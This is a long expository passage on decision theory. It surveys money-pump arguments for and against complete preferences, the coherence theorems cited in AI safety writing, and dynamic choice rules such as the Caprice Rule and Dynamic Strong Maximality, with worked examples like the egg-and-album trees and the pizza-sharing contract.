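5. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact does later. This is the Principle of Future-Choice Independence. Moving on is therefore irrational even if the agent goes on to take B.

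The resulting rule requires an agent to take an option now if moving on leads to a choice between a worse version of it and something the agent does not prefer to that worse version. An agent that follows the rule takes A at the start of the single-souring tree, so it cannot end up with the worse version of A.

Caution does not help in every tree. Suppose the agent must first pick one of two branches, one offering A− or B and the other offering A or B−, where B− is the album minus a dollar. On either branch it may end up with the worse version of something it could have had on the other. This pump is also non-forcing, so Gustafsson constructs another, the Precaution Money Pump, in which A−− is the egg minus two dollars:

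| Choice | The agent can take | Or |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | move on to choice 2 |
| 2 | A−− | move on to choice 3 |
| 3 | B | move on to choice 4 |
| 4 | A | take B− |

The agent reasons backwards again. At choice 4 it might take either option. Moving on from choice 3 could therefore leave it with B−, so the rule requires it to take B. At choice 2 it is in effect choosing between A−− and B, and it might take either. Moving on from choice 1 could therefore leave it with A−−, so the rule requires it to take A−. It pays a dollar for an egg it could have kept for free. Gustafsson adds that an exploiter could threaten the agent with a long series of such pumps and demand a large sum to leave it alone.

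### Testing the principles

The pump works only if the gap between two options remains when either one carries a small cost. Gustafsson stipulates that a gap remains when some cost is added to at least one of the options, and assumes that if this holds for one option, it holds for the other. This assumption is safe for agents with a multi-utility representation. If such an agent has a gap between A and B, one of its utility functions ranks A strictly higher and another ranks B strictly higher, and a small enough cost to either option reverses neither ranking.

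Future-Choice Independence is also plausible. In 2016 Gustafsson held that moving on is irrational if the agent then takes A−, but fine if it takes B. He now rejects this view because it would make the rationality of a choice depend on the future. But the principle has an odd result for an agent that is certain it will take B, perhaps because it always settles such choices the same way. The rule of caution still forbids it to move on, although it expects no loss. Gustafsson grants that this may seem puzzling, and replies that his derivation assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs. That is true, but it makes the conclusion harder to accept, which is a reason to doubt one of the premises.

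The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has challenged Rational Decomposition. Suppose an agent is torn between two rankings:

- B above A above A−
- A above A− above B

The first ranking supports swapping the egg for the album, and the second supports swapping the album for A−, but making both swaps is unacceptable on either ranking. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the pair, but on neither swap by itself, could not guide the agent at any particular moment. If the ban instead applies when the agent is about to make the second swap, then that choice is irrational, and Rational Decomposition holds after all.

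After this reply, the argument depends on Decision-Tree Separability, since without that principle the last choice could be the irrational one. Gustafsson defends the principle by comparing the egg the agent passed up to a sunk cost, which should not influence a later decision. But attending to sunk costs is a mistake when it leads people to act against what they now prefer. An agent with a gap between B and A− has no preference between them to act against, so it loses nothing by letting its past choices decide. If it refuses to choose anything worse than an option it has already declined, it will never take A− in the single-souring tree.

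The same point applies to the Precaution Money Pump. The agent can keep the egg by declining every offer, without ever going against its preferences. The cautious choice of B at choice 3 rules this out. At choice 1, the cautious agent therefore accepts a certain loss of one dollar to avoid a possible loss of two dollars, which it could also avoid by choosing differently later. An agent with gaps that follows the rule is sure to lose, which counts against the rule at least as much as against the gaps.

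Gustafsson also considers whether completeness is too demanding for a limited mind, since nobody can store a ranking of every possible pair of options. He treats a preference as a disposition to reach a ranking when one compares the options, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing their sum. This answers the worry about storage, but it does not address the case of Aumann's cocoa drinker, who has compared the options and still cannot name the odds at which she would switch.

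### Why the other axioms need completeness first

Gustafsson defends the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in the order completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The argument for completeness assumes none of the other axioms, but each later argument assumes all the axioms before it, so the later arguments fail if the argument for completeness does. He describes the argument for continuity as only almost a money-pump argument.

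Transitivity shows why. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but does not prefer X to Z. There are three possibilities:

- The agent prefers Z to X. Its preferences are cyclic, and the Upfront Money Pump works.
- The agent is indifferent between X and Z. A small cost breaks the tie, so it prefers Z to X−. If the cost is small enough, it also prefers X− to Y. This creates a cycle among Y, Z and X−, and a similar pump works.
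- The agent has a gap between X and Z. A small cost need not break the gap, so no cycle appears.

In the third case the Upfront Money Pump fails too. At the last choice the agent might take X or Z. Moving on from the second choice could therefore give it something better or worse than Y, so it isn't required to take Y or to pay at the start. Gustafsson excludes this case by appealing to completeness. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* argues that the pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences can have gaps, so it matters whether hard cases involve gaps or only indeterminate preferences.

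Such an agent can still lose money to offers it doesn't expect. It picks Z over X, pays a cent to swap Z for Y, and pays another cent to swap Y for X. If it knows about the offers in advance, it sees that picking Z would leave it with X minus two cents, so it takes X at the start.

Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for Suzumura consistency, which he calls Strong Acyclicity, without assuming that the agent can rank everything. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that many decision theorists do not require complete preferences, only ones that could be coherently extended to complete preferences. For options with certain outcomes, the arguments for Suzumura consistency support much the same standard, since Suzumura-consistent preferences always have a completion. For lotteries, a coherent extension would also have to satisfy independence, and Gustafsson's argument for the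 version of that axiom in the expected-utility theorem relies on completeness.

### The theorems behind the coherence argument

Writers on AI safety have often supported the coherence argument by citing "coherence theorems" instead of money pumps. Thornley examined the results they cite and concluded that none shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated plans.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
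|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent's preferences over lotteries fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | It assumes completeness and does not concern losses |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | The same |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another representation of preferences that satisfy certain axioms | It does not concern losses |
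| Dutch book arguments | An agent can be led into a sure loss if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability, or if it does not update them by conditionalization | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither losses nor preferences |
| Complete class theorem | An undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

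The complete class theorem comes closest, because it does concern dominated policies. A policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. As Thornley states the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to all possible circumstances.

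A small example shows how the theorem works and where it needs completeness. Suppose an agent scores three policies as follows:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | 6 | 5 |
| Carry nothing | 1 | 8 |
| Wear a raincoat | 5 | 4 |

The umbrella dominates the raincoat, so no probability of rain makes the raincoat best. The umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above 3/8, and carrying nothing is best if it is below that. The general proof treats each policy's scores as a point in space. If no available point dominates a given one, a flat surface separates the available points from the points that would dominate it. The direction perpendicular to that surface gives the probabilities.

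The proof needs the scores. If one policy leads to the egg and another to the album, and the agent cannot rank these outcomes, no single set of numbers describes its preferences. Then there are no points to separate, so the proof cannot derive any probabilities.

Even a successful money-pump argument would rest on substantive premises such as Decision-Tree Separability, so it would not be the kind of theorem these writers need. Gustafsson's conclusion is also about what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument's conclusion is about what advanced artificial agents will be like.

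### Replies to the audit

One critic objected that Thornley overstates the case in concluding that there are no coherence theorems. Every theorem has conditions, the critic argued, and a plain-English summary need not list them all. The critic also offered a small theorem about an agent described by a function that gives the amount it would pay to move from any state of the world to any other. Suppose no cycle of moves loses the agent money. If the agent would pay to move from the first state to the second and from the second to the third, then it would not move from the third back to the first, even for free. The critic noted that the theorem assumes completeness, because the function assigns a number to every pair of states. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles, so it does not show that the agent maximizes expected utility.

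The two largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error. Much depends on how one uses the phrase "coherence theorems". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses it for the results of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey, but states that these results assume axioms about preferences. It also mentions incomplete preferences as a challenge to utility models. Using the phrase this way is harmless, but it is an error to treat the axioms as something the theorems prove.

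Another critic tried to repair the argument by assuming that whenever an agent cannot compare two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a pump, because the agent has no reason to object. The conclusion is then supposed to follow from the complete class theorem. But an agent with no reason to object to a swap also has no reason to accept it, so this is the non-forcing pump again. The same critic compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which avoids dominated plans only because it has no preferences, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is neither dominated nor an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley answered that a rock also fits complete preferences, since one can describe it as indifferent between everything. He added that an agent can have a gap between B and both A and A− however capable it is.

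Other critics observed that Thornley's agent can avoid dominated plans only if it knows the offers in advance, reasons backwards and follows a suitable policy. Thornley agreed, and later became less sure that predictions about advanced artificial agents' behaviour should assume such foresight. This concession matters because an agent surprised by each offer can lose money in ways that a forewarned one would not. But surprises can also leave an agent with complete preferences worse off than if it had known the offers in advance.

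The strongest reply is that even if an agent's preferences have gaps, an observer may be able to describe whatever it does as maximizing some utility function. Aumann's partial converse implies this for every undominated plan in a single decision tree with finitely many outcomes, provided the agent knows the tree and can randomize among its plans.

That result allows a different function for each tree. Suppose the agent takes the egg over the album today, and next month, in a choice it did not foresee, takes the album over the sweetened egg. No function that scores the sweetened egg above the egg can fit both choices. But if the agent had foreseen both choices and could keep both prizes, it would have done better to take the album first and the sweetened egg second. So the more of its choices an agent plans together, the closer its behaviour should come to maximizing a single function. This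 supports part of the coherence argument's claim, although an observer could not tell from the agent's preferences which function its behaviour would fit.

### Hammond's derivation from behaviour

The economist Peter Hammond reaches completeness without money pumps, by setting conditions on behaviour in decision trees. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, states three:

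- Behaviour is defined in almost every finite decision tree. The exceptions involve chance events with zero probability.
- Behaviour at any point is the same whether the rest of the tree stands alone or belongs to a larger tree. This is dynamic consistency.
- The acceptable results depend only on which results the tree makes available, and not on its shape.

Together these conditions imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. Adding a continuity condition yields expected utility.

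Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, reformulates the theory in terms of mistakes that the agent should have recognized beforehand. The agent's behaviour rule must name at least one acceptable move at every choice in every tree. Hammond defines the agent as weakly preferring one of two options if choosing it from the pair is acceptable. Since at least one of the two is always acceptable, weak preference always holds in at least one direction, so preferences are complete. Hammond quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that "Abstention from a decision cannot exist", and treats abstaining, where possible, as one more option.

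This kind of completeness is a property of the ranking an observer infers from behaviour. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Grilo (2026) posted a summary by the AI model Claude, endorsed by Hammond, of Hammond's 1988 argument. In the discussion, Grilo and a commenter agreed that the result shows only that one can represent the agent's behaviour as complete. If both options are acceptable under the rule, they count as tied in the theorem, even if the agent could not compare them.

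The objection is right about completeness, but Hammond's other conditions still exclude the behaviour that distinguishes gaps from ties. Suppose an agent finds either option acceptable in a choice between A and B, and in a choice between A− and B, but only A acceptable in a choice between A and A−. Consider three trees that make the same three results available:

| Take now | Or move on and choose between | Possible sets of acceptable results |
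|---|---|---|
| A | A− and B | A alone; A− and B; all three |
| A− | A and B | A− alone; A and B; all three |
| B | A and A− | B alone; A alone; A and B |

Dynamic consistency determines what the agent does after moving on, which leaves only the sets in the last column. Because the three trees offer the same results, the acceptable set must be the same in each. The only set listed for both of the first two trees contains all three results, but that set is not listed for the third. So no behaviour rule can combine this pattern of choices with Hammond's conditions.

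Dynamic consistency plays the same role here as Decision-Tree Separability does in Gustafsson's argument. Both require the agent to treat a choice between A− and B the same way whether or not it has just passed up A. An agent that takes account of what it has passed up violates both conditions, so neither argument shows that its preferences must be complete.

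## Decision rules that avoid dominated outcomes over time

In the single-souring tree, each choice fits the agent's preferences, but together the choices can leave it a dollar worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this kind of situation a dynamic choice problem. An agent with preferential gaps can solve it by using its earlier choices to decide between options that its preferences don't rank. Philosophers and economists have proposed several exact rules for this, which differ mainly in how much the agent has to remember and how far ahead it has to look.

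### The Caprice Rule

Elliott Thornley's Caprice Rule is the simplest such rule. An agent following it never chooses an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. In the single-souring tree, an agent that moves on has turned down A (the egg), so the rule forbids A− (the egg minus a dollar) and the agent takes B (the album).

Thornley proves that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that strict preferences are transitive and the agent knows the decision tree and can predict its own later choices. The rule would be much less attractive if it sometimes did require this.

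1. The agent foresaw the second choice, so it moved on only because at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X.
2. The rule forbids Y only if the agent strictly prefers X to Y.
3. Taking Z instead goes against the agent's preferences only if it strictly prefers Y to Z.
4. By transitivity, it would then strictly prefer X to Z. Both Y and Z would be worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

Longer trees work the same way. The agent can pick any outcome for which the tree contains no strictly preferred alternative, and head for it. It will never meet a better outcome along the way or pass one up.

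Without transitivity, the proof fails. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z. It may pass up X because Z is not worse than X. The rule then forbids Y, so the agent must take Z although it prefers Y.

An agent that can't foresee its later options might pass up the egg expecting to get the album, and then find that it can only choose between the egg minus one dollar and the egg minus two dollars. The rule as stated forbids both. A sensible version would let the agent take the better of the two. Thornley argues that such a loss comes from the agent's lack of knowledge and need not indicate a defect in its preferences.

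The rule also has to apply to everything the agent ends up with, not to each item separately. Suppose the agent picks the egg over the album, and someone later offers it the album minus a dollar as a free extra. This offer is worse than the album it turned down, but refusing would be absurd, since accepting would leave the agent with both items instead of one.

### Why the agent must also look ahead

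In the single-sweetening tree, an agent can take A now or move on and choose between B and A+. The Caprice Rule permits the agent to take A, even though it prefers A+ and could get it by moving on, because it has not previously turned anything down. To avoid this loss, the agent has to compare complete plans before its first choice. It strictly prefers moving on and taking A+ to taking A, so it moves on. It may then take either A+ or B, because neither is worse than anything it could have had.

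The agent has to recognize that its later choice is up to it. If it merely predicts that it will take B later, it may still stop at A.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of moving through a decision tree:

- A naive agent always follows the plan that looks best among those still open, without asking whether it will stick to it.
- A sophisticated agent works backwards from the last choices and considers only plans that it expects to carry out.
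- A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and keeps to it, even if a later step goes against its preferences at the time.

The differences are easiest to see when tastes change. Suppose Anna would most like to go to a bar and have one drink, and would rather stay at home than have five. She knows that after one drink she will want four more. If she is naive, she goes out intending to have one drink but has five. If she is sophisticated, she stays at home. If she is resolute, she has one drink and leaves, although by then she would rather stay and drink more.

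An agent with gaps in its preferences can end up with a dominated outcome even if its preferences never change. In the single-souring tree, a naive agent that accepts any maximal option may set out for B, reconsider at the second choice and take A−, even though it could have had A, which it prefers. A resolute agent that sets out for B takes B because it sticks to its plan.

A sophisticated agent cannot predict its second choice from its preferences. In 1995 Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed splitting such a problem into cases, one for each choice the agent might make later. If it will take B, it may either take A at the start or move on. If it will take A−, it takes A at the start. The agent then compares the solutions, A and B, and may follow either, but it never follows the plan that leads to A−.

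### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a single rule that works for all three kinds of agent. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is permissible at a given point if it meets two conditions:

- It is strongly maximal among the plans still open.
- The agent did not previously have another acceptable plan that it strictly prefers.

Strong maximality, Richard Bradley's rule for a single menu, differs from ordinary maximality only when preferences are not transitive. The first condition makes the agent look ahead, so it rules out A in the single-sweetening tree. The second condition rules out A− at the end of the single-souring tree. Because the second condition only narrows down plans that the first already permits, it never makes the agent choose something worse by its current preferences.

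In Petersen's example, the agent keeps everything it picks. It first picks either A or B+, then either A+ or B.

| First pick | Second pick | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | yes |
| A | B | no, because B+ and A+ together are better |
| B+ | A+ | yes |
| B+ | B | yes |

The agent never ranks A+ against B. But if it starts with A, it must take A+ next, whereas if it starts with B+, it may take A+ or B.

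### What Petersen's theorems guarantee

Petersen aims for an agent that never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to. Most of the results assume only Suzumura consistency. When outcomes are certain, that assumption alone protects an agent with no foresight from forcing money pumps, because such a pump needs a cycle that contains a strict preference. The agent can still incur a loss that its preferences permit but do not require, which Dynamic Strong Maximality is meant to prevent.

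| Way of choosing | When outcomes are certain | When chance plays a part |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The agent can reach every strongly maximal outcome and no others | Its later choices fit its earlier plans if probabilities do not depend on those plans |
| Sophisticated | The agent reaches a strongly maximal outcome | Its later choices fit its earlier plans, even if probabilities depend on them |
| Resolute | The agent carries out a plan that was acceptable at the start | The same |

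For choices to fit earlier plans, an acceptable plan must stay acceptable for as long as the agent can follow it, and anything the agent finds acceptable later must be part of a plan it already found acceptable. The theorems about chance assume that the agent's preferences do not change as it moves through the tree, and that it compares plans by expected value under each of its utility functions, using a single set of probabilities.

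The AI researcher John Wentworth suggested that examples built on small decision trees might matter less in a larger world with many more opportunities to trade. Petersen replies that the theorems do not depend on the size or complexity of the tree.

The condition on naive agents is that the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A version of Newcomb's problem breaks this condition. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time puts $1 million in a transparent box only if it expects the agent, on seeing the money, to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. At the start, planning to leave the $1,000 has an expected value of about $990,000, and planning to take both boxes has an expected value of about $11,000. But once the agent sees the million, taking both boxes gives it an extra $1,000, so a naive agent abandons its plan to leave the second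 box. Incomplete preferences do not cause this, because the agent always prefers more money to less.

Petersen's theorem for sophisticated agents covers such cases, but its guarantee is limited. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would take both boxes, so it never counts the better plan as available. Its choices are consistent, but it will probably leave with $1,000, whereas a resolute agent will probably leave with $1 million.

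Petersen also proves that a sophisticated agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences is not safe if it uses strong maximality alone, even with Rabinowicz's splitting procedure. Suppose the agent has the intransitive preferences from the discussion of the Caprice Rule: it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and has a gap between X and Z. It can take Z now, or move on and choose between X and Y. Working backwards, it expects to choose X later, so it compares Z only with X and may take Z. But it could have had Y, which it prefers to Z. Backward induction discarded Y before the agent could compare it with Z. Dynamic Strong Maximality rules out Z because it compares all the plans open at the start. This example cannot arise with transitive preferences, because the agent would also prefer X to Z.

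Petersen extends the rule to agents that discover new choices as they go. The extended rule forbids any option worse than one the agent knew it could have had. An agent that follows this rule may still miss a better option it did not know about, but an agent with complete preferences may too.

In a later paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, Petersen characterizes the most permissive preference-based rule that allows an agent with incomplete but transitive preferences to be dynamically consistent. Permissiveness matters because consistency alone is easy to achieve. An agent could adopt one completion of its preferences and always follow it, or refuse to part with anything unless offered something better. In the single-souring tree, either policy could forbid B from the start, although the agent does not consider B worse than A. A more permissive rule forbids only what the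 agent must avoid to stay consistent, and otherwise lets it choose freely between options it cannot rank.

### Keeping what one holds

An agent may need much less memory when it can compare each new option with what it has. *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu 2021) studies a decision maker who goes through a list of options, holding one at a time, and keeps the one she holds whenever she cannot rank it against the next. *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu 2019) describes the same procedure as voting in which each new candidate faces the winner so far. Both papers work out which patterns of choice the procedure can produce and what an observer can infer from them about the underlying preferences.

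If strict preferences are transitive, a decision maker who swaps whenever, and only when, she is offered something she strictly prefers always ends up with a maximal option. Each option she holds is better than the last, so anything better than her final option would also have been better than whatever she held when it was offered. She would have taken it then and never swapped it for something worse. She therefore needs no record of what she has turned down.

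A drawback is that the result can depend on whether she sees the egg or the album first. The procedure also relies on direct comparisons. Suppose she holds the egg and can get the sweetened egg only by first swapping the egg for the album. She refuses that swap, so she never gets the extra dollar. To get it, she would have to look ahead and accept a swap that is not an improvement by itself.

### The holiday puzzle

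An agent can also lose money by making two choices that each look harmless, even if nobody offers it a worse version of anything. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley discusses a puzzle that Brian Hedden introduced in 2015. In it, you cannot rank a safari against a scuba-diving holiday, even if one of them comes with $50. On Monday you put $50 in either the box with the safari tickets or the box with the scuba tickets. On Tuesday you take one of the boxes.

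| Box with the money | Box you take | What you get | Could you have had something strictly better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safari | Safari | Safari + $50 | no |
| Safari | Scuba | Scuba | yes, Scuba + $50 |
| Scuba | Scuba | Scuba + $50 | no |
| Scuba | Safari | Safari | yes, Safari + $50 |

On Monday neither box is a better place for the money. On Tuesday you have no preference between the boxes, wherever you put it. But if you take the box without the money, you have thrown away $50. Bradley presents the puzzle as a conflict between three claims:

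- Preferences can be incomplete.
- Every maximal option is permissible.
- It is irrational to take the box without the money on Tuesday.

Hedden seems to reject the third claim, the philosophers Martin Peterson and Adam Elga reject the first, and Bradley rejects the second. On Bradley's view, an option is still impermissible if something available is strictly better, and permissible if it is at least as good as everything else. But if an option is maximal but not optimal, preferences alone do not determine whether one may choose it.

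Levi's stricter rule, E-admissibility, does not solve the puzzle. On Monday, every completion of your preferences ranks Scuba + $50 above Scuba, so none ranks Scuba alone first. If you then put the money with the safari tickets, Scuba + $50 is no longer available, and some of the completions that ranked it first now rank Scuba first among the remaining options. E-admissibility therefore permits you to choose Scuba, even though your preferences have not changed.

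Bradley's solution distinguishes choosing from picking. A shopper who takes one of many identical cans of soup is picking, because she has no reason to prefer that can over the others. When options are tied, any way of picking will do. Bradley argues that when there is a gap between them, some ways of picking are more rational than others, and the agent should pick so that its choices fit together over time. So if you put the money with the safari tickets, you are committed to taking that box.

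Unlike a plan, such a commitment can cover a choice that the agent did not foresee. Someone who makes a claim is committed to its logical consequences, even those she has never thought of, and Bradley thinks that choices create commitments in a similar way. If you learn only on Tuesday that you will have to pick a box, you have no earlier plan to follow, but you can still take the one with the money.

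Bradley defends this way of picking by arguing that an agent that follows it never ends up with one outcome when it could have had another it strictly prefers, unless its preferences change or were irrational to begin with. His argument is informal and covers cases where every maximal option comes first on some completion. He leaves a more general proof to later work. He also leaves open how strong commitments are, and suggests that they might fade or give way to a change of heart. Commitments of this kind are a more plausible description of people's obligations to their past choices, but an agent that can drop a commitment can also lose the $50.

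### Depending on options that are gone

Except for Mu's procedure, these rules can make what an agent is permitted to do now depend on options that are no longer available. Elga considers this a serious defect. Suppose one person is offered Scuba or Safari + $50, and another faces the same two options after putting the money in the safari box herself. They have the same preferences and the same possible futures, but only the first is permitted to take Scuba. This conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle behind Gustafsson's argument for completeness.

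One reply is to include the past in the description of the outcomes, so that Scuba after passing up Scuba + $50 counts as a different outcome from Scuba alone. Bradley objects that the two differ only in their history, and that this does not justify a difference in preference. Hammond's theory is more accommodating because, according to Grilo's summary, it requires anything that ought to affect a decision, including regret and sunk costs, to be counted among the decision's consequences. But the reply removes the gap in preferences it was meant to preserve. If the agent strictly prefers Safari + $50 to Scuba after passing up the money, its preferences already settle Tuesday's choice, and it needs no special rule.

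Another reply is that Monday's choice changes the agent's state of mind. The philosopher Robert Williams suggests that choosing an option removes every completion on which that option was not the best, and Sarah Moss suggests that a decision involves identifying with one completion. On either view, the past matters only through the agent's present attitudes, so an exact duplicate of the agent would choose the same way. Bradley objects that putting $50 in a box should not change a person's attitudes so much. These views also exclude compromises such as the earlier option (4, 4), which is maximal but is not best on any completion.

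Bradley prefers to let the past influence picking but not choosing. Preferences then rule out options in the same way whatever the agent has done before, and past choices matter only where preferences leave the decision open. This does not fully answer Elga, since what the agent does on Tuesday still depends on what it did on Monday, but it makes the dependence much easier to accept. Critics of planning ask why anyone should carry out a plan that goes against her present preferences. That is a fair question for Anna when she leaves the bar, but it does not apply to an agent that takes the box with the money, because that agent does not prefer the other box. Rejecting the dependence means either permitting people to throw away $50 or denying that they can have gaps in their preferences, and both seem harder to accept.

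Hedden ignores the past because he thinks what it is rational to do should depend only on one's current state of mind. But memories are part of that state, so a rule that uses what the agent remembers, accurately or not, would still treat any two agents with the same state of mind alike.

The agent needs only some of those memories. Under the Caprice Rule with transitive preferences, it can forget any option it turned down if it also turned down a better one, because anything worse than the forgotten option is also worse than the better one. A resolute agent needs to remember only its plan, but it must be able to survey the whole tree at the start. If the agent loses its record or its plan halfway through the single-souring tree, its preferences will not stop it from taking A−. An agent that permanently adopted one completion of its preferences would not need to remember any of this, but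 its choices would no longer show any gaps.

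## Whether an agent would complete its own preferences

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them, because otherwise they do worse by their own standards. Wentworth had earlier thought incomplete preferences were harmless, because an agent that has them can act like a market whose traders can veto deals, and such a market is hard to exploit. Nate Soares then pointed out that the traders could also sign contracts with one another.

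### Two vetoes and a pizza

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John and David have to share a pizza, and they value the toppings as follows:

| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Now and then someone offers to swap John and David's pizza for a different one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. If they have mushroom, they turn down anchovy because John objects. If they have anchovy, they turn down pepperoni because David objects. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two, just as the agent in the running example has a gap between the album and both versions of the egg.

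Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair would then have a complete ranking, from best to worst, of sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If the two swaps happen equally often, the pair eats pepperoni more often, mushroom less often, and anchovy as often as before.

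The swaps may not happen equally often. Suppose the pair shares a pizza on 120 evenings, starting with mushroom on 30 of them and with anchovy on 90. Each evening brings one offer, which is equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. On average, the pair ends up with:

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 90 | 10 | 310 | 160 |
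| Both give up their vetoes | 10 | 70 | 40 | 300 | 210 |
| John gives up one veto, and David gives up the other with probability 1/3 | 10 | 90 | 20 | 320 | 170 |

The full contract is bad for David, who loses anchovy on 30 evenings and gains it on only 10. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize the contract. If David gives up the veto with probability 1/3, then on average the pair gains anchovy on 10 evenings and loses it on 10. On net, 10 mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings, and both people do better.

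The vetoes are wasteful because no single weighting of David's and John's interests justifies both. Suppose we add up their utilities, with weight w on David's and 1 − w on John's. Refusing to swap mushroom for anchovy makes sense only if w is at most 1/3, and refusing to swap anchovy for pepperoni makes sense only if w is at least 2/3. By the partial converse to Aumann's result, some randomized plan must therefore be better for both people.

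### The general claim

Wentworth and Lorell extend the argument to any system with finitely many states that accepts a swap exactly when it prefers the new state. Its preferences are strongly incomplete if three of its states follow the pattern of mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. They claim that a system with strongly incomplete preferences can add preferences at random so that some probability moves from a less preferred state to a more preferred one.

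In the notation of the egg and album example, suppose the system adds a preference for B over A with probability p and a preference for A+ over B with probability q. The frequency of B varies continuously with both probabilities, rising with p and falling with q.

1. Set both probabilities to 1 and compare the frequency of B with what it was originally.
2. If it is now lower, keep p at 1 and reduce q. At q = 0 the frequency is above the original and at q = 1 it is below, so by the intermediate value theorem some q in between restores it exactly.
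3. If it is now higher, keep q at 1 and reduce p in the same way.

B is then as likely as before, so A+ gains whatever probability A loses. In the pizza example, the pair eats anchovy on 70 evenings when p and q are both 1, on 100 when q is 0, and on the original 90 when q is 1/3. Having A+ instead of A may also affect which other states the system reaches later. Wentworth and Lorell expect these further changes to be improvements but do not prove it.

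Without strong incompleteness, two states that are both unranked against a third must also be unranked against each other. The states therefore fall into groups, with no preferences inside a group and the same preference between every member of one group and every member of another. Numbering the groups in order gives a utility function that represents the preferences. This also covers the case where David's veto survives the random draw. The pair still does not rank anchovy against pepperoni, but it now prefers both to mushroom, so both can get the same number.

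Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because a system that has them gains by changing them. They summarize this as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

### What the contract requires

The members have to agree on terms. If John gives up one veto, he gains overall when David gives up the other with a probability above 1/6, and David gains when that probability is below 2/3. Any probability in between is better for both than no contract, but John wants a high one and David a low one. If neither knows how much the other cares about anchovy, each has a reason to exaggerate. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, voluntary trade without a subsidy generally cannot capture every possible gain. Wentworth and Lorell allow for such breakdowns in bargaining.

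The members must also have similar expectations. Suppose John expects 60 mushroom evenings and 60 anchovy evenings, while David expects 10 and 110. John then wants David's probability to be above 1/2, and David wants it to be below 2/11, so no contract of this kind suits both. Wentworth and Lorell note that differing beliefs create opportunities for bets and insurance, which might still make a deal possible.

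Contracts are also not always worth making. Here each member gains 10 points over 120 evenings, so neither would give up more than 10 points to draw up and enforce the contract. They gain nothing if one of the two swaps never comes up.

Real markets suggest that these obstacles are serious. Most economists deny that a typical market behaves like a single utility maximizer (a "representative agent"). Wentworth and Lorell reply that, in that case, somebody could earn money by arranging the missing contracts. A simpler explanation for why the contracts are missing is that many of them would cost more than they would bring in.

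A single agent doesn't face most of these problems, because it has no members who bargain or keep secrets from each other. It only has to notice that it prefers the new distribution of outcomes to the old one, as stochastic dominance requires. The argument for a single agent depends mainly on how it trades.

Wentworth and Lorell's traders ignore the future when they consider a swap but take it into account when they sign a contract. The article acknowledges this inconsistency and suggests that it might arise when a designer, evolution or a training process shapes the preferences of a shortsighted agent. Alternatively, the members could value each pizza partly for what they can later trade it for. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza is worth having, though less so as the evening goes on and less time is left to trade. The contract would then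 have to be a policy that responds to the time and to new information. This weakens the conclusion, because such a policy is not a fixed ranking of pizzas.

### Thornley's reply

Elliott Thornley replied that the veto rule causes the loss, not the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent that looks ahead swaps mushroom for anchovy if it knows it can then get pepperoni, just as it moves on in the single-sweetening tree. It thus gets the improvement the contract was meant to bring, even though its preferences still have a gap.

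An agent that cannot foresee the later offer keeps the mushroom. But since it does not know what it missed, it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

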